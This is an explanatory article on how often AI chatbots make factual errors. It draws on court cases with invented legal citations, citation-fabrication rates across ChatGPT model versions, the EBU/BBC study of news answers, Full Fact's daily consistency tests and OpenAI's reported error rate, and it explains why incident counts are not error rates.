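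Counts also depend on definitions, as three British examples show. Charlotin had 59 British cases in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October by including suspected cases. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarizes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone. One of them concerned a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. That is a misuse of AI, but the complaint wasn't that the model had stated something false.

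### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents on record depends on at least four things:

incidents recorded = answers given × error rate × share that users fail to catch × share that someone else notices and records.

A rise in the total can come from any of the four factors. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion by September 2026. Suppose each user gets answers to ten factual questions a week, and the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 5% over that period. Users in 2023 would get 100 million wrong answers a week, and users in 2026 would get 600 million. Each person would encounter half as many errors, one every two weeks instead of one a week, but the total would be six times as large. If people also became twice as likely to notice and report an error, recorded incidents would rise twelvefold.

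In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users. They checked all of the more than 8,000 resulting citations against two legal databases, and counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. While the rate fell by a factor of about 20, the number of American court decisions on record involving invented citations rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024.

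The rate then rose. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, five times GPT-4o's rate, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But this increase can't account for the fourteenfold rise in American decisions from 2024 to 2025, especially since GPT-5.1 appeared only near the end of that period. Wider use, less checking or better detection must explain much of that rise.

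The models also cited different kinds of case, which complicates the comparison. GPT-3.5 mostly named landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. Drawing on obscure cases may produce a better argument, but it is a harder task, and the result takes a person longer to check.

Newer models also put more citations in each document. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Inventions probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But if the number of citations per document doubles, the rate of invention per citation has to halve to keep the expected number of inventions per document the same.

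eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise. If people had merely become better at finding these cases, it argues, they should also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a good argument about searches of old rulings, which remain available. It works less well for detection by judges. A judge in 2023 who didn't think to check a citation left no ruling about it for anyone to find later.

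For the same reasons, the database can't show that hallucination is common in legal work. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases known by mid-December 2025 as a tiny fraction of American litigation. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI and checked properly, so nobody can calculate how often AI-drafted filings contain invented citations. The database does show that chatbots kept inventing citations well after Altman's deadline, and that some users trusted the chatbots enough to submit the results under their own names.

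Experts run into hallucinations too. Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, contained invented references, even though their reviewers belong to the field that builds these models.

### Questions about the news

A survey that grades a fixed set of answers can measure how often they contain errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended an earlier BBC study in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists working in 14 languages assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

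In October, EBU (2025) reported at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31%. Major accuracy errors appeared in 20%. These errors included both invented details and outdated information, so the figure doesn't show how much the assistants made up. But outdated statements are still false, so 20% is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate.

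Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would have been about 34%. Tech Brew (2025) reports significant faults in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. Most of Gemini's faults concerned sourcing, including answers with no source at all. Poor sourcing is a fault in a news service, but it doesn't necessarily make an answer false. Other answers were wrong. For example, Perplexity stated that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

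There were signs of improvement. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had significant faults. ASIS International gives 37% for the later study, but that study's overall share was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the part comparable with the first. The fall is substantial for a matter of months, though well short of a halving. The EBU and BBC still concluded in their full report that AI assistants were not a reliable way to get the news.

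The broadcasters have an interest in that conclusion, because the assistants compete with them for readers and use their reporting. The questions also concern recent events, where a model's training helps least. The broadcasters recognized that their results, which apply to the assistants of 2025, would soon be out of date. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU's members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

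### The same question on different days

Most tests record an answer once, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

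Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, such as a policy or figure that had since changed. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving coherent answers.

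These errors are less dramatic than an invented court case and harder to notice. A statement about benefits that was true last year, or is true in England but not in Scotland, comes with no warning and may well have a real source behind it. Inconsistency is also hard for a user to see. If a chatbot is right on nine days out of ten, a person who asks on the tenth gets a confident false answer and has nothing to compare it with. Asking again might reveal the problem, but few people do that when the first answer sounds certain.

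The study asked only 22 questions, all chosen for a British public, so it can't establish an error rate for ordinary use. But it shows that chatbots still make errors on practical subjects as well as on the obscure facts that test designers look for. The consumer organization Which? found similar errors. Copilot said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT said travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries. Neither is true as a general rule, and a traveler could lose money by relying on the first.

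### How often an ordinary user meets an error

The closest available measure of everyday use is still OpenAI's finding that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers contained at least one major error. This is far below the 20% in the EBU study, but the two are hard to compare. OpenAI tested a newer model on all kinds of subjects, while the broadcasters asked only about the news and had journalists grade the answers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a low figure, and outsiders can't repeat its test.

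Even if the figure is exactly right, people still regularly encounter errors. Someone who reads 20 such answers a week has a 70% chance of seeing at least one with a major error, if errors are independent. At the same error rate, if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users received only one answer a week, about 70 million of those answers would contain a major error.

Many of those users won't notice the errors. The EBU and BBC report notes that many people trust AI assistants to be accurate. Readers usually discover an error in a summary or a piece of advice only if they check it or act on it. In court, an opponent and a judge have reason to check each citation, but most people who ask a chatbot about a refund have no one checking the answer for them.
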